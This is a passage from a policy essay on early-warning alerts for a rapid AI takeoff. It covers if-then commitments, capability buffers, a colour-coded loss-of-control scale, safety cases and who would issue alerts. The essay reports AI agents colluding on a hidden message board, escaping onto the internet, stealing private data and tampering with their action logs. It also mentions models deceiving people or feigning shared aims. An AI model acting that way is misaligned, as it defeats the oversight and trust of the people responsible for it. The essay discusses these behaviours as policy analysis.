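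People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on such a promise. Someone who expects it next year can expect protections then, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than some testing. A takeoff watch lacks this advantage because it depends on a forecast date.

Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests show the tripwire is near. This is close to a hurricane watch, but the buffer is measured in ability rather than time. Suppose an AI would be dangerous if it could complete tasks of a certain length, and a company acts when its models can complete tasks a quarter that long. The length then has to double twice. If it doubles every seven months, the company has 14 months to prepare. If it doubles every four months, the more recent rate, the company has eight. A company that needed a year would have had enough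 time at the old pace but not at the new one. Companies could instead set the buffer in months and recalculate the matching level of ability whenever the pace changes.

OpenAI acted on one of these commitments in August 2026, when it paused development after judging that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its framework required a pause at that level. According to Fortune, this was the first time the company had stopped any AI development over safety. So a written threshold can lead a company to stop, at least briefly.

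However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework. The company had good reason to, since much of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. But a threshold is a weaker commitment than it seems if the company can change it on reaching it. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, but this is also a company's judgement about its own models.

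*Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that companies should pause AI development now because people have already let thresholds pass without acting. If someone in 2020 had listed what should stop AI development, the list might have included an AI that deceived people or pretended to share their aims. AI models have since done such things or come close. The argument is only partly convincing, because someone imagining a past commitment can always include whatever has since happened, but it is still a good reason to write down real commitments early.

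Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold back companies that see large profits ahead, and thinks regulation will be necessary. Until regulation exists, he says, a promise could include an escape clause that releases a company if a rival that hasn't made the promise is close to building a more capable model. Two companies that distrusted each other could both use the clause when the promise mattered most. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

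A related proposal would put such commitments into a treaty between countries. A critical commentary, *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, asks whether this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. That description is fair unless the treaty includes a buffer longer than the time it takes to stop.

### Other proposals for AI alerts

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose a colour-coded scale from 0 to 5 for the danger that people lose control of AI. The level depends on seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission. The three modelled the scale on Britain's terrorism threat levels, the US military's DEFCON system, the World Health Organization's pandemic phases and a US scale for cyberattacks.

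| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is spreading |

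This scale resembles the hurricane categories more than a hurricane watch, because it grades what has already happened. An official at Level 3 would know that conditions had worsened but not how much time was left to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in use at scale.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to assign a level. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, stole private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it combined at least three of the signs with attempted concealment, which suggests Level 4. Officials who had tied different actions to those levels would have had to agree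 on the level before they could act.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, proposes a US council of company experts and security officials that would meet weekly, consider weak signals together and make decisions "before the picture is complete." NHC's advisories, issued every six hours, serve a similar purpose, because with a regular schedule nobody has to decide whether the news is bad enough to call a meeting.

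OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for another approach, which needs no alert. Developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the full, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation. Training would then stop unless someone had shown that it was safe enough, so no one would first have to show that it was dangerous, as an alert system requires. This suits decisions inside a company but does less for a government that needs a year's notice to change the law.

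### No past takeoffs to learn from

NHC can measure its past errors, but no takeoff has happened, so the factor of two in the example is a guess. If the true factor were three, a six-month response starting now would have a 26% chance of finishing late, up from 16%, and the earliest reasonable date would be less than three months away. The AI Futures Project's large revision in November suggests an error that large is possible.

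Until forecasters have a track record on smaller questions, officials can choose responses that make sense across the range of plausible errors. Writing an emergency plan is worthwhile whether forecasts are typically off by a factor of two or a factor of three, but the best date to begin a long pause could shift by months depending on which it is. This is another reason to start with a watch.

### The companies hold the data

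The companies with the best evidence of a takeoff could also gain or lose from what it shows. A company might play down a speed-up to avoid restrictions or exaggerate it to impress investors. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest AI internally first, so much of the research could become automated without outsiders noticing.

They suggest that governments require standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast models are improving, how the company divides its computing power, and what has gone wrong. Outside auditors could also work inside the companies, as US nuclear inspectors and bank examiners do. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so at least some people at the companies accept the idea in principle. Required reports would do more to give outsiders access to information than to fix the companies' conflict of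 interest, because a company could still choose how to measure its own progress. The auditors would have to check the methods too.

### An alert can change the takeoff

Unlike a hurricane, an AI takeoff might speed up because people have prepared for it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet advances, but the launch alarmed them into a space race. Within a year Congress had put billions into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. A government that heard an AI takeoff warning might likewise pay its own companies to develop AI faster.

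Companies might also respond in opposite ways. Leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

In the earlier example, if an alert set off a race and brought the median date forward from 12 months to 9, the six-month response would have a 28% chance of finishing late. If the alert led to a slowdown and pushed the median back to 18 months, the chance would be 6%. If there were no alert and everyone waited three months before starting the response, the chance would be 34%. Even an alert that starts a moderate race can therefore leave people better prepared than issuing no alert would, though a faster race would also do harm of its own.

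A watch may carry less of this risk than a warning, because the office would use it to ask people to report, plan and practise. The office could also brief governments privately, but the news might leak, and those who heard it first would gain an advantage.

If a warning prevented a takeoff by persuading companies to pause, critics would call the warning a false alarm, and nobody could prove them wrong. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing two forecasts, one assuming that nobody slows down and one assuming a pause. The AI Futures Project already attaches such a condition to its 2027 forecast.

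### Who would issue the alert

NHC has legal authority, a public record and one clear job, and no organisation has all three for AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give every country the same evidence. Guterres wants countries to agree on how to evaluate risks and on the safeguards those risks require. The panel might one day issue a watch, but it would need access to company data.

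U.S. proposals differ on who should be able to stop a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow it down or shut it down. A rival Senate bill, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would have left that power with the companies. That month, President Trump and some technology executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

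The NHC issues hurricane warnings but doesn't order evacuations, which suggests that the office issuing AI takeoff alerts needn't also have the power to act on them. It would need good data and public trust more than the power to shut anything down. Chan and colleagues raise the danger that a government might use its powers to slow every company except a favourite. Keeping the two jobs apart would help with this, because the government would find such a move harder to justify if an independent office hadn't issued a warning.

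### The case against alerting early

A takeoff may not be coming soon, or at all, if bottlenecks hold research back or r turns out to be below 1. Slowing AI down would delay its benefits, including new medical treatments. Governments could keep powers they took in a hurry after the reason for them is gone. Early rules could protect against the wrong risks, and Karnofsky expects that some of today's tests and protections may look ill-conceived within a year or two. Repeated alerts with no takeoff would also make the office less credible.

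These arguments are strong against an early warning but weaker against an early watch. Suppose that finishing the six-month response in time prevents a loss of 150. Waiting three months raises the chance of finishing late from 16% to 34%, which adds 27 to the expected loss. If the response costs 10, waiting can save at most 10, so it is a mistake however much the forecast improves. If the response costs 100, as a long pause might, waiting makes sense if there is more than a 27% chance that new evidence will show the pause to be unnecessary.

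Waiting for better evidence is safer with hurricanes than with AI, because AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure. Anyone who wants to put off an expensive response should therefore be able to say what evidence they are waiting for and when they expect to have it.
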